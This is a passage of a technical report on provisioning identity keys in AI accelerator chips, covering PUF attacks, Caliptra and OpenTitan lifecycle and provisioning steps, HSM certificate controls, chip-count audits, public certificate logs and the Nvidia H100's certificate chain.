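Here *w* is a list of the chip's fixed delays, and *Φ*(*C*) is a list of plus and minus ones that anyone can compute from the challenge *C*. A learning program only has to find a *w* that fits the recorded answers. In *PUF Modeling Attacks* (2014), Rührmair and Sölter reported that 6,500 answers from a chip with 64 switches and less than a second of computing were enough to predict 99% of new answers. Combining five such PUFs raised the requirement to 78,000 answers and 18 to 39 minutes of computing.

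Strieder, Frisch and Pehl (2021), in *Machine Learning of Physical Unclonable Functions using Helper Data*, observe that every PUF design meant to resist machine learning has eventually been attacked successfully. Eight combined PUFs with 512-bit challenges were once thought to be beyond the methods then available.

These attacks do not carry over directly to an SRAM PUF that produces an identity key. The raw response normally stays inside the chip, so the attacker has no responses to learn from. Each cell also depends mainly on its own transistors, so an attacker who knew the values of a thousand cells would learn little about the next one. A poorly designed interface removes this protection. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable* (2025) warns that an attacker who can choose which cells to query could map the whole memory from hashed responses,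 unless the hash includes a fresh random number.

Some vendors may derive keys from a strong PUF by giving it a fixed list of challenges. Strieder and colleagues showed that this can be unsafe even if no response leaves the chip. With a repetition code, the public helper data reveals which responses agree with each other, and a neural network can learn from this. For one type of PUF, 800 challenges and helper bits reduced the uncertainty about the key to a single bit. Most of the experiments used simulated PUFs, but the result is a good reason to ask which kind of PUF a "PUF-based" accelerator contains.

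### PUFs compared with fuses

| | Secret in fuses | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip without power** | The bits remain, and a laboratory may be able to image them | There is no response to read |
| **Dead die from the scrap bin** | Still readable | Nothing to read if the memory can't start |
| **Chip starting up** | The secret moves from the fuses to registers | The response also goes through a decoder, which an attacker can measure or disturb |
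| **Key in use** | A laboratory can try to probe the registers | The same |
| **Public data to protect** | None | Helper data |

*Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concluded that SRAM PUFs are only marginally more secure than conventional key storage, because standard failure-analysis equipment can recover the full response. Helfmeier and colleagues similarly described a PUF as only a layer of obfuscation against an attacker who can probe a running chip, since the attacker can read the registers directly.

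The RP2350 readout somewhat strengthens the case for PUFs, because it works on a chip that no longer functions. With an SRAM PUF, the attacker has to keep the chip working while opening it, and designers can concentrate defences such as tamper sensors on the short period when the key exists. Breakdown and via PUFs lack this advantage because their patterns are permanent.

Keeping an accelerator working after opening it is difficult, but a good laboratory could probably do it. Manufacturers usually mount the die face down, so the back of the silicon, where the Berlin group worked, is directly under the cooler. The attacker also doesn't need to run the whole accelerator at full power, since a security block like Caliptra finishes deriving its keys in a fraction of a second.

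The strongest arrangement is to encrypt the secret under a PUF key and store it in fuses, because an attacker then has to defeat both the fuses and the PUF on the same chip. This does not protect against an attacker who can read the decrypted secret from a register, so the vendor still has to protect the start-up process. A buyer should ask for laboratory tests of that process on the accelerator chip itself, including power measurements, clock glitches and altered helper data, because the published attacks were on microcontrollers, FPGAs and 65 nm test chips.

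## Running the provisioning step on the test line

Fuses and PUFs protect a device secret once it is in the chip. The factory must first create or deliver the secret, get a certificate for the matching public key and close the debug ports, in the right order, on every chip. Caliptra and OpenTitan both publish a procedure for this. Caliptra is the closer model for an accelerator, but the two have much in common because Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's lifecycle controller. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) also announced that OpenTitan chips are in production.

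### Lifecycle states

A tester needs deep access to a new chip to find manufacturing faults, but the same access would let someone read the secrets of a finished chip. To prevent this, a chip moves through its lifecycle states in one direction only, so nobody can return a finished chip to an earlier state that allows more access. The table draws on the provisioning guide and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025). The ports it lists are for JTAG, a standard debug connection.

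| State | What the factory does | Debug access |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw** | Sends an unlock token | Only the lifecycle port, which reads and changes the state |
| **TestUnlocked** | Tests the die and writes the tokens for later states | All ports and scan chains |
| **TestLocked** | Moves the die to another site | Only the lifecycle port |
| **Manuf** | Writes the device secret and most other fuses, and gets the certificate | The lifecycle port and, if the vendor wants it, a chip-level port; no scan chains |
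| **Prod** or **ProdEnd** | Ships the chip | Only the lifecycle port, unless someone with the vendor's debug key signs a request |
| **RMA** (return) | Looks for faults in a returned chip | All ports and scan chains, but the chip first clears the working copies of its secrets |
| **Scrap** | Retires the chip | Only the lifecycle port |

The tokens are 128-bit passwords. Each company must choose its own token for leaving Raw, which is the same in every chip of a design. The factory writes the others into fuses during TestUnlocked. It can lock a chip for transport and reopen it up to seven times. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the lifecycle controller, a token in fuses works only after the factory has locked the partition that holds it. If the test program doesn't lock the partition, the chip won't advance, so the fault shows up on the line straight away.

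A chip in Prod can still enter RMA if someone supplies the token and holds a particular pin active, but a chip in ProdEnd never can. Shipping in ProdEnd therefore removes one way for attackers to get in, but makes returned chips harder for the vendor to diagnose.

### The Caliptra sequence

CHIPS Alliance leaves the choice of factory stage to the vendor. The steps are:

1. The tester sends the Raw token, and the chip moves to TestUnlocked.
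2. The tester runs electrical tests. They can include trial writes to a small fuse partition set aside for this purpose, where a bad word does not stop the chip from working.
3. The tester writes the lifecycle tokens and a token for debugging during manufacture, then runs more tests.
4. The tester sends the token for Manuf. The scan chains close.
5. The tester writes the remaining fuses, including hashes of the public keys that the chip will use to check firmware, and details for the certificate such as the serial number.
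6. The chip generates the encrypted device secret (the UDS seed), or the factory supplies it.
7. The tester requests a CSR and reads it out together with an authentication tag.
8. The HSM checks the tag and signs the certificate.
9. The tester can store the certificate in memory on the chip or board.
10. The tester moves the chip to Prod or ProdEnd.

If the chip generates the seed itself, its boot code writes the 512 bits to the fuse controller in 8 or 16 pieces, depending on the width of the fuse rows. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1 of this code, the boot code then burns the partition's locking digest and sets a success or failure bit. The tester has to read that bit and reject the chip if the write failed.

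By default, the random number generator raises an alarm after 41 identical bits in a row, the limit calculated earlier, but a vendor can set a different limit. Another setting bypasses the conditioning step so that engineers can study the raw noise. An auditor should check both settings on the production line, because a seed drawn in bypass mode could be biased.

CHIPS Alliance's documents are not fully consistent about externally supplied seeds. The main specification allows an HSM or another source to supply the 512-bit seed to the fuse controller, but the subsystem hardware specification allows only Caliptra to write to the seed partition. A vendor that wants to inject seeds should resolve this before finishing the design. An auditor should ask which route the vendor built, since it determines whether the tester handles the seed.

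The chip prepares two certificate requests, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum, signs each with the matching private key and checks its own signatures. It packs both requests into an 8,272-byte message that ends with the 64-byte tag. The post-quantum signature on the finished certificate takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve one, so vendors keep the signatures in ordinary memory. The chip can rebuild the rest of the certificate from the details in its fuses.

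The HSM does not have to sign the certificates while the chip is in the tester. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes a case in which a vendor builds chips for one large customer. The vendor collects the CSRs and sends them to the customer, who signs the certificates when the chips arrive. Chips for the open market leave the factory with their certificates already signed.

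### The OpenTitan sequence

OpenTitan divides provisioning between two sites. At wafer test, the tester unlocks each die, tests it and writes its device identifier and unlock tokens. A provisioning appliance can collect this data and send it, encrypted, to the vendor's cloud service. The factory then locks the dies and ships the wafers. If someone steals a wafer in transit, its dies will not run without their tokens.

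At the packaging site, another appliance authenticates to the cloud service and receives the list of identifiers and the secrets it needs to sign certificates. The tester reads a chip's identifier, gets the matching tokens from the appliance and unlocks the chip. After the usual electrical tests, the tester moves the chip to Prod, or to a similar state for development parts, and loads the provisioning software. Caliptra instead provisions a chip before it enters Prod.

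To inject a secret, the chip and the appliance first have to agree on an encryption key. The chip draws a temporary private number *r* and sends the public point *R* = *rG*, its identifier and an authentication tag. The appliance checks the tag. It has a long-term private number *s* with public point *S* = *sG*, and it draws a new number *e* with public point *E* = *eG* for this one exchange. Both sides can then compute the same two points:

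- the appliance computes *eR* and *sR*;
- the chip computes *rE* and *rS*.

The results match because *e*(*rG*) = *r*(*eG*), and likewise for *s*. Both sides hash the points together with part of the identifier to get the keys that encrypt and authenticate the payload, which holds the device secrets and the finished certificate. An eavesdropper who has only *R*, *S* and *E* cannot compute these keys. The provisioning software contains a list of permitted values of *S*, so an outsider who does not know *s* cannot load a secret of their own. The chip erases *r* when provisioning is complete.

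With self-generation, the chip creates its secrets, writes them to the fuses and locks the fuses. It then exports its public key and identifier with a tag. The appliance checks the tag, signs the certificate and returns it with another tag, which the chip checks before storing the certificate.

At the end of both methods, the chip starts the factory software, derives its identity key again and compares the public key with the one in the certificate. This check is useful because the key also depends on a hash of that software, so the chip gets a different key if the factory loads a different version from the one the vendor planned for. CHIPS Alliance's sequence does not list this comparison, so a Caliptra vendor should add it. Ideally, the tester would send a fresh nonce and verify the chip's answer against the stored certificate chain instead of relying on the chip's own report.

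### What passes through the tester

| Method | Data the tester handles | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Caliptra, seed from the chip** | Status bits, CSR, tag and certificate | Nothing that helps to compute the identity key |
| **Caliptra, seed from outside** | The same, plus the seed if the vendor sends it through the tester unencrypted | Compute the identity key, with the help of the class key |
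| **OpenTitan, injection** | Identifier, unlock tokens, *R*, tag and encrypted payload | Unlock stolen dies; the payload is useless without *r* or the appliance's private numbers |
| **OpenTitan, self-generation** | Identifier, unlock tokens, public key, certificate and tags | Unlock stolen dies |

OpenTitan delivers the tokens to each die in readable form, so they need careful handling that they may not get. If a vendor uses the same tokens for a whole product, someone with one leaked test log can unlock every locked die in transit. Giving each die its own tokens avoids this, but the tester then has to look them up for each die.

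### How the HSM recognizes a genuine, unprovisioned chip

A chip in the tester does not yet have a certificate that could authenticate its CSR. Caliptra 1.0 therefore did not rule out the swapped requests and forged identities described in the first section.

CHIPS Alliance added a key for authenticating CSRs in version 2.0. The chip computes

tag = HMAC(*K*, message)

where *K* is a 512-bit key built into the chip and the message contains both requests. The HSM has the same key, computes the tag itself and signs only if the two match. Replacing the CSR no longer works unless the attacker knows *K*. The check must take place inside the HSM as a condition for signing. If the tester's computer does the checking and then asks for a signature, an attacker who controls that computer can skip it.

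The tag can be trusted only while *K* stays secret. *K* is another class key, which CHIPS Alliance has the vendor set at the same late design stage as the obfuscation key. Anyone who extracts it from one chip, or copies it from the design files, can tag requests for the whole product. Chips load *K* only in the Manuf state, so an attacker can't use a finished chip to tag new requests. A chip that disappears from the line while in Manuf can still tag them, so the factory has to count chips in this state carefully.

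The tag also does not show that the seed is secure. Suppose a dishonest operator supplies a seed from outside and knows the class key that decrypts it. The chip still produces a genuine tag, and the vendor certifies an identity key that the operator can compute. If the chip generates its own seed, the operator does not have a copy from which to compute the key.

The tag includes no random challenge from the HSM, so a recorded request stays valid. Resending it only produces another certificate for the same key, which is harmless in itself but makes the vendor's chip count wrong. The HSM should look up each public key and return the existing certificate if it has already signed one.

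The HSM can't inspect a chip's fuses to confirm that the chip is unprovisioned, so it has to rely on the lifecycle rules and on records. OpenTitan's appliance receives a list of die identifiers from wafer test, and the vendor can have it refuse any identifier that is not on the list or that already has a certificate. This limits the number of forged identities to the number of dies on the list, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because identifiers are not secret and an insider could use those of scrapped dies. The factory should therefore remove a die from the list as soon as it fails.

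OpenTitan doesn't specify how the chip and the appliance obtain the shared key for their tags. A vendor could use a class key, as Caliptra does, or write a different random key into each die at wafer test and send an encrypted copy to the appliance at the packaging site. With per-die keys, extracting one key would expose only that die, but the wafer tester might have access to the keys as they are written. Intel's patented PUF scheme, described earlier, serves a similar purpose without writing a key. Hashing a class key together with a per-die key is better still, because an attacker needs both. With a class key alone, a single leak undermines every certificate the vendor issues for that design from then on, so the extra work at wafer test seems worthwhile for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

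### Encrypted fuse data for Nvidia's Jetson modules

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers that other manufacturers build into robots, cameras and similar products. These manufacturers burn some of their own keys into the module's fuses, often in a factory they do not fully trust. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes how to do this without exposing the keys to the factory.

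Each Jetson chip has 64 AES keys of 256 bits in its permanent memory, and Nvidia can assign 46 of them to manufacturers. Since there are more manufacturers than that, Nvidia derives further keys from key number 62. A manufacturer sends Nvidia an RSA public key, which Nvidia uses to encrypt a derived encryption key and authentication key before sending them back. In a secure room, the manufacturer's HSM encrypts and signs the fuse data. The factory receives only the resulting file and loads it into the Jetson module over USB. The module decrypts the data and burns the fuses.

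A counterfeit module without Nvidia's built-in keys can't decrypt the file, so the method also provides a crude check that the chip is genuine. But the built-in keys are class keys, shared by many chips, so anyone who extracts one can decrypt every recorded file that depends on it. In Nvidia's example, the manufacturer prepares one file and sends it to the factory. This works well for a value that all modules share, such as the hash of a firmware-signing key. For a secret unique to each module, the manufacturer would need a separate file for each one, because reusing a file that contained a "device" key would give every module the same key.

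The tool burns fuses in the order the file lists them, without checking whether one depends on another, and the wrong order can make a module unusable. Nvidia tells operators to treat a burn as successful only if both the factory computer and the module report success. An auditor should look for both messages in the logs. The auditor should also check which options the operators used, because a manufacturer can prepare a file for a dry run, which burns nothing, and one option skips Nvidia's protective key. The procedure covers keys that belong to Nvidia's customers, so it is not evidence of how Nvidia provisions identity keys in its data-centre GPUs.

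### Provisioning at wafer test or after packaging

The main argument for writing keys at wafer test is that a failed write loses only a bare die, whereas a failure after packaging also loses the memory stacks and the assembly work. Suppose that one write in a thousand fails, a die costs $300 and a finished package costs $3,000. The average loss is then 30 cents per chip at wafer test and $3 per chip after packaging. This difference is small for an accelerator, and trial writes at wafer test, like those in Caliptra's test partition, reduce it further by catching most bad fuse blocks before packaging.

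Scrap is a bigger concern. If the factory provisions a million dies at wafer test and loses 3% of them during assembly and final test, 30,000 rejected parts contain live identity keys. The factory has to track those parts until someone destroys them. If it provisions near the end of final test instead, most faulty parts never receive a key.

Parts that still work should have their fuses erased before they go to scrap. In CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification, Caliptra's processor does not start in the Scrap state, so the boot code's erase command can't run there. The tester should send the command and confirm that the fuses read as all ones before changing the state to Scrap, which also requires an active signal on a pin.

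Caliptra's lifecycle rules are another reason to wait. The vendor writes the seed while the chip is in the Manuf state, and a chip in Manuf can't return to TestLocked. A vendor that writes the seed at wafer test must therefore either ship the die in Manuf, where the chip-level debug port may be open, or complete the certificate and move the die to Prod before shipping it. The full scan functions are off in both states, so the packaging site would have to unlock debugging on each chip before running scan tests, and would still have only a reduced set of functions.

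Using several packaging sites can favor provisioning at wafer test instead. If a vendor has all its wafers tested at one site but uses three packaging companies, provisioning after packaging requires an HSM, a protected network and trained staff at three sites instead of one. OpenTitan's appliances can store messages during a network failure so that production can continue, but records from different sites may then reach the vendor's registry late. Two chips with the same key could leave different factories before anyone compares their records.

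For most accelerators, the vendor should write identifiers and tokens at wafer test, along with a per-die authentication key if it uses one. The device secret and the certificate should wait until the package has passed its other tests. The vendor should write everything at wafer test only if it trusts that site much more than its packaging companies and can account for every scrapped die.

### Failures on the line

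Some mistakes stop a chip at once, but if the test program fails to write the seed, the chip works normally with a worthless identity. The seed fuses contain only zeros, which Caliptra decrypts with the class key as usual. The result looks random, and the CSR and its tag are valid. But every chip with the same fault computes the same secret, so anyone who obtains one such chip has the identity of them all. To catch this fault, the vendor can request a CSR from a sample chip before writing its seed, then configure the HSM to reject that public key. If a PUF supplies the decryption key, chips with blank seeds have different public keys, so the factory has to check for a missing digest instead.

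An unlocked seed partition is also easy to miss. Caliptra keeps the lifecycle tokens and the seed in separate partitions, so the rule that blocks a token from an unlocked partition does not cover the seed. OpenTitan stores the root key in the same partition as the RMA token, according to the fuse controller's *Theory of Operation*. If that partition were left unlocked, the chip could not enter RMA, but the vendor might not find out until a customer returned the chip.

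Test keys can reach customers if a line uses an engineering configuration by mistake. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE provisioning*, which covers a security block designed by Arm, describes a safeguard in which the factory must first set a blank chip to either test mode or production mode. In test mode, the hardware hides the built-in class key, so engineers can practise provisioning without exposing the production key. The factory must still ensure that no test-mode chips are shipped to customers.

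The table lists faults that these designs make possible, and is not a record of reported incidents.

| Failure | Likely cause | How it shows | Check before shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplicate secrets** | The tester sends one seed or file twice, or the generator repeats itself after start-up | Two CSRs contain the same public key | Compare each key with all earlier ones from every site |
| **All-zero seed** | The program skips the write or ignores the failure bit | Many chips share one public key, if the decryption key is a class key | Have the HSM refuse the public key of a blank chip |
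| **Unlocked partition** | The program skips the digest | The chip works normally, but the digest is blank | Read the digest after a reset |
| **Test keys in a shipped part** | The line uses an engineering HSM or configuration | The certificate leads to a test root, or the chip accepts firmware signed with a test key | Check the certificate against the production root and try test-signed firmware |
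| **Wrong certificate** | The tester mixes up replies for several sockets, or loads the wrong software version | The chip's signatures do not match its certificate | Send a fresh nonce and verify the answer |
| **Interrupted write** | The chip loses power or resets during burning | The chip reports an error, and the controller rejects a second write | Reject the chip and destroy it if the seed can't be erased |
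| **Chip left in Manuf** | The program skips the last step | The chip still produces tagged CSRs on request | Read the state through the lifecycle port |

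## Issuing certificates and accounting for every chip

An HSM on a test line may sign thousands of identity certificates a day, and it can sign for a key made on a laptop as easily as for a key in a chip. Vendors limit what each signing key can be used for, so that one bad site cannot forge identities for every product. They can also compare the number of certificates a site has issued with the number of chips it has made, and require an explanation for any excess certificates.

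### Root, product and site keys

Relying parties trust the vendor's root key. If the vendor signed every chip's certificate with that key, each test line would need constant access to it, and a thief who got it could forge a certificate for any chip the vendor makes. Vendors therefore usually keep the root key offline and use it only to certify a few intermediate keys, which can sign other certificates. Typically, the root key certifies an intermediate key for each product, and the product key certifies another for each test site. The site's HSM uses that site key to sign the chips' certificates.

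NVIDIA (2026) describes such a hierarchy for switch trays, the units in a rack that connect its GPUs to each other. A tray's identity key is in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. The hierarchy has a common root, an intermediate for TPM identities at NVIDIA's headquarters, and below that the provisioning facilities' intermediates, which sign the trays' certificates. NVIDIA writes that "multiple instances exist for each manufacturing facility", which could mean one per site or several. For the VR NVL tray, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists one root, one product intermediate and four intermediates below it, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. A customer can see which of the four signed a tray's certificate, but the list doesn't name the facilities.

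The TPM also has a second key, with a certificate from the TPM's own manufacturer. Nvidia's facility can encrypt a random number for that key and check that the TPM recovers it before signing anything. A new accelerator die has no such second key. (The next section covers the separate chain for Nvidia's GPUs.)

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | How the vendor recovers |
|---|---|---|
| **Root** | Any product, from real or invented sites | Replace the root key in every relying party's software |
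| **Product intermediate** | Any chip of that product, from real or invented sites | Certify the existing site keys again under a new intermediate; the chips keep their certificates |
| **Site intermediate** | Chips of that product that appear to come from that site | Cancel the site's key and issue new certificates to every genuine chip it signed for |

These limits work only if the relying party's software enforces them. Suppose a vendor's GPUs and its cheap network cards share a root, and a customer's program checks only that a certificate leads back to that root. A thief with the site key for network cards could then forge GPU certificates. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *PKI Certificate Policy* (2024), which covers Matter smart-home devices, restricts each intermediate to one vendor by putting the vendor's number in the intermediate's certificate, and a product number can restrict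 it further.

A vendor can also keep signing keys out of the factory. Keyfactor's *Manufacturing and Device Identity Provisioning* describes the company's own product for doing this, a box in the factory that passes certificate requests to a central certification authority over an authenticated connection. The factory then has no signing key to steal, but the line can't get certificates while the connection is down. This seems a good tradeoff for accelerators, because a site that makes 42,000 chips a month needs to certify only about one a minute, and a Caliptra vendor can store the CSRs during an outage and get the certificates signed afterwards.

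### What the certificate should contain

An identity certificate has to contain the chip's public key. It should also give the model, the die identifier and the issuing site, which the vendor can already identify from the name of the site intermediate. If a site has several HSMs, the vendor will want to know which one handled each chip, in case one turns out to be faulty. CHIPS Alliance reserves 16 bytes of Caliptra's fuses for the manufacturing HSM's identifier and another 96 bytes for the certificate's details.

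Vendors often sell the same die as several products, with different numbers of working cores or different speeds. Export limits depend on performance, so an export officer needs to know which product the vendor sold. If the site signs the certificate before sorting the chips into products, the certificate can give only the type of die, not the model.

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) requires the vendor to report whether the factory injected only the device secret, both the device secret and the identity key, or neither. A vendor could include this in each chip's certificate. The customer would still be relying on the vendor's word, but could hold the vendor to it for that particular chip.

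The customer's name and the destination country belong in the vendor's records rather than in the chip's certificate. They are often unknown at final test and can change, while a Caliptra certificate is meant to last for the life of the chip.

### Who can make the HSM sign

Nobody can approve thousands of certificates a day by hand, so people approve a batch and the HSM checks each request against that approval. Snowball Tech, a supplier of factory provisioning equipment, describes authorizations that specify the product version, factory, quantity and time window. Its HSM rejects any request outside these limits. For an accelerator, the HSM should apply the same limits and also check the CSR's tag, die identifier and public key, as described in the previous section.

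The quantity is a quota, which the HSM enforces with a counter. Microchip's *Secure Production Programming Solution* advertises this as a way to stop overproduction, since a contract manufacturer can program only the number of devices that the customer has specified. A quota also limits forgery, because someone who takes over the tester's computer can obtain only as many certificates as remain in the current batch. This is a reason to approve a day's production at a time instead of a quarter's. Sites will ask for some margin so that retests don't stop the line. A margin of 1% on 42,000 chips leaves room for 420 forged identities, so the vendor should investigate how the site used it.

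Raising a quota, loading new HSM software and activating a site key should each require more than one person. The Matter policy of the Connectivity Standards Alliance describes the usual method, in which *m* people hold shares of the data that activates a key, and any *n* of them must be present to use the key. Three out of five is a reasonable choice if the test house employs no more than two of them. Otherwise its staff could act without the vendor. For the servers that run *Private Cloud Compute*, its cloud AI service, Apple also has a third-party observer monitor the process before it issues certificates.

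The HSM should log every signature in a way that exposes later changes. It can do this with a hash chain:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the newest log entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and *H* is a hash function. Deleting or editing an entry changes every hash after it. If the HSM signs the latest hash and its counter each hour and sends them to headquarters, the site cannot rewrite the log without creating a mismatch. The chain doesn't ensure that entries are true, so if the tester supplies a false die identifier, the log will preserve it.

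### Sending the records to a registry

After provisioning, an OpenTitan appliance sends each certificate to a device registry, where buyers can look up their chips. Records can arrive late, so the registry needs a way to detect missing ones. Palmer advises designers to assume that attackers have fully compromised the manufacturing network, so a missing record may be the result of an attack. The HSM should number and sign each record, and the registry should raise an alarm if a gap lasts longer than, say, a day. OpenTitan also tells manufacturers to include an increasing counter in each injected payload, which provides a second sequence to compare.

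To account for every chip, the vendor has to add shipments, returns and scrapped parts to the certificates in the registry. These additional records should preferably come from people who don't run the HSM.

The companies that hold these records depend on how the chip is sold. Trippel and colleagues distinguish three cases for Caliptra:

| | Vendor and owner are the same | Vendor builds for one owner | Vendor sells on the open market |
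|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes the device secret** | The owner | The vendor | The vendor |
| **Signs the certificate** | The owner, during production or later from a secure database of CSRs | The owner, when the chips arrive | The vendor |
| **State at delivery** | The owner runs the whole process | The chip has a secret but no certificate | The chip is complete except for the owner's random value |

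When a vendor builds for one owner, two companies count the chips independently. The owner can sign only for chips that have arrived and whose keys match the CSRs, so extra CSRs on the vendor's list do no harm. The owner still needs evidence that each CSR came from a real Caliptra block. Checking the tag requires a class key, so the vendor must either share that key or vouch for the list. A regulator is worse off in this case because the only certificate comes from the company under inspection. A regulator has the same problem with a cloud company that designs its own accelerators and never sells them.

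A buyer on the open market can add its own certificate. According to the Open Compute Project draft on device identity, the buyer then has to trust the vendor's hierarchy only when it issues that certificate. If someone later steals a vendor signing key, the buyer's programs can keep trusting chips already in the fleet. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor has extra slots for customers' certificate chains, according to the company's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

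### A hypothetical count with 300 certificates too many

Palmer recommends auditing both the number of certificates the vendor signs and the quantities it produces and scraps. In an invented example, a vendor processes 1,000 wafers of 60 dies each and expects 70% of the dies to become working accelerators, which should give 42,000 identities. At the end of the run, the HSM's counter reads 42,300.

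The difference may not exist, because a true yield of 70.5% would mean the wafers produced exactly 42,300 good chips. A yield forecast is too rough to reveal a few hundred forgeries, so the vendor has to use the number of packages that passed final test. The counter must also count chips rather than signatures, because each Caliptra chip gets two certificates and a signature counter would read about 84,600.

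Suppose the final-test records show 42,000 good chips, of which 41,600 have shipped and 400 are in stock. The vendor now has to sort the other 300 certificates. It finds 150 retests, 30 reworked chips, 30 replacements from older wafers and 70 chips that failed after certification:

42,300 − (42,000 + 150 + 30 + 30 + 70) = 20 unexplained

| Cause | Entry in the HSM log | Record that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
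| **Retest** | The same die identifier and public key appear twice | The tester ran two sessions on that chip |
| **Rework** | The same die identifier appears with a new public key | The site enrolled a PUF again, or loaded different factory software into an OpenTitan chip |
| **Replacement** | The die identifier is from a wafer outside the run | There is an order for replacements and a test record for the older wafer |
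| **Failure after certification** | The entry looks normal | The scrap log lists the chip, and the chip is in the bin |
| **Overproduction** | The die identifier is from a wafer or die that the vendor never released | The foundry shipped extra wafers, or the packaging company used extra memory stacks |
| **Forged identity** | The identifier may belong to a rejected die | The tester has no electrical measurements to go with the request |

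Counting memory stacks is a useful check because they come from another supplier. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, 300 extra accelerators would use 2,400, while 300 identity keys on a laptop would use none. Rework also deserves a close look, because if a chip's secret is in locked fuses and its software hasn't changed, its public key can't change either, and a second key for the same die has no innocent explanation.

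Suppose the 20 unexplained certificates carry the identifiers of dies that failed wafer test. Someone may have packaged the rejected dies and sold them as good, or used their identifiers to certify keys from elsewhere. If all 20 dies are still in the scrap store, the identities are forged.

The search would have been easier if the HSM had returned existing certificates for known keys, because it would not have counted the 150 retests.

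### Forgeries that leave the total correct

An insider can forge an identity without changing the total. If a packaged chip fails a late test just before it would have received its certificate, the insider can submit a CSR for a key made on a laptop, using the failed chip's identifier, and alter the test record so that the failure appears to have come after certification. The records then show one certificate issued to one chip that was later scrapped, and both the certificate and the scrapped chip exist. With Caliptra, the insider also needs the class key to tag the CSR.

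To catch this, the site can start each scrapped chip before destroying it and compare its public key with the one in its certificate. In the example, that is only 70 chips, though some may be too damaged to start. The vendor should also cancel every scrapped chip's certificate, so that anyone who checks the list of cancelled certificates will reject the forged identity.

Counting also fails if someone steals a site key, because signatures made on another machine don't advance the HSM's counter. It doesn't reveal a clone either, because the clone shares a genuine chip's certificate.

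### Public logs of issued certificates

A relying party could defend itself against a stolen site key by rejecting any certificate not listed in a public log. The thief would then have to publish every forged certificate in the log, where the vendor could find it. Major web browsers already apply a similar rule to website certificates.

Such a log has to be append-only, so that its operator can add entries but not remove or change them unnoticed. The operator hashes every certificate, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it signs and publishes. For a log of ten million certificates, 24 hashes (768 bytes) are enough to prove that the log includes a particular certificate. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

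The closest existing example for AI hardware seems to be an Apple ledger. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes it as an append-only, verifiable record of all the Google Cloud hardware in Apple's AI service, including systems with Nvidia GPUs. It covers one customer's fleet, not everything a chip vendor has made. Matter puts its root certificates in a public ledger but makes publishing intermediate certificates optional. Nvidia offers the certificates of its signing authorities for download through its Device Identity Services. Publishing these certificates helps customers check a chip, but it doesn't show how many chips the authorities have signed for.

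Vendors have good commercial reasons to object to a complete log. Anyone could count how many accelerators of each model a vendor certified each week at each site, well before it reported its sales. If the die identifiers encode the wafer and position, a competitor could also estimate the yield. A regulator would want some of the same numbers, for instance to compare production with declared exports.

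The vendor can hide most of this by logging *H*(*r* ‖ certificate), where *r* is a random value that it delivers with the chip. Someone who has the chip's certificate and *r* can check that the entry exists, while everyone else sees only a hash. The total number of entries remains visible, though combining all products in one log makes it less informative. Adding dummy entries would hide the number of real ones, but then outsiders could no longer use the log to limit how many identities the vendor can issue.

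Even a fully readable log would not let outsiders recognize a forged chip. The owner of a website can search a log for certificates in its own name that it never requested, but no owner would be checking for a chip that doesn't exist. A vendor could therefore log forged identities, and finding them would require comparing the entries with the wafer and scrap records. A regulator would need confidential access to those records, and to the *r* values, to make much use of the log.

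## How current AI accelerators get their identities

CHIPS Alliance and OpenTitan publish their provisioning steps, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. Nvidia doesn't publish these steps for its data-centre GPUs. Its documents and one outside study show where the H100 stores its identity key and who certifies it, but not how the key is created.

### The H100's key and its five certificates

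The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell and Rubin. According to Nvidia's article introducing the H100's security features, each chip's fuses hold a unique private identity key, and "the public key is retained" for provisioning the certificate. The two keys are a 384-bit elliptic-curve pair.

The outside study is by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University. On a server with eight H100s, they intercepted calls inside Nvidia's driver and verification tool and extracted the certificates. A verifier works through five of them:

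| Certificate | Signed with | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Root** | Its own key | The verifier's local copy, which replaces the one from the driver |
| **Model** | The root key | Nvidia's driver |
| **Provisioner** | The model key | Nvidia's driver |
| **Device identity** | The provisioner key | The GPU |
| **Attestation** | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |

Only the last two certificates are specific to one chip. Nvidia has to issue the device identity certificate, but the GPU produces the attestation key's certificate itself. It derives the attestation key from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware, then signs the key's certificate with its identity key. The GPU can therefore certify its new attestation key after a firmware update without Nvidia's help.

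Nvidia therefore has no technical need for a copy of the private key once it has issued the certificate, but that isn't evidence that it deletes any copy.

The certificate may also reach the product later than the key. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), describes the driver building the device certificate from a public key in the GPU's EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip. The driver can't sign for Nvidia, so the signature must come from the factory or from an Nvidia server. If the EEPROM is soldered to the board, as is usual, it is first connected to the GPU at board assembly, probably after the key is written to the fuses. Someone would then have to keep the public key or read it out again, which may be what "retained" refers to.

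### What Nvidia leaves open

Nvidia's wording fits both ways of creating the key. A factory machine could generate the key pair, write the private key into the fuses and keep the public key, or the chip could generate its own pair and export the public key for someone to keep. Gu and colleagues say the key is burned during "silicon manufacturing", which could mean wafer test at the foundry or final test at a packaging company.

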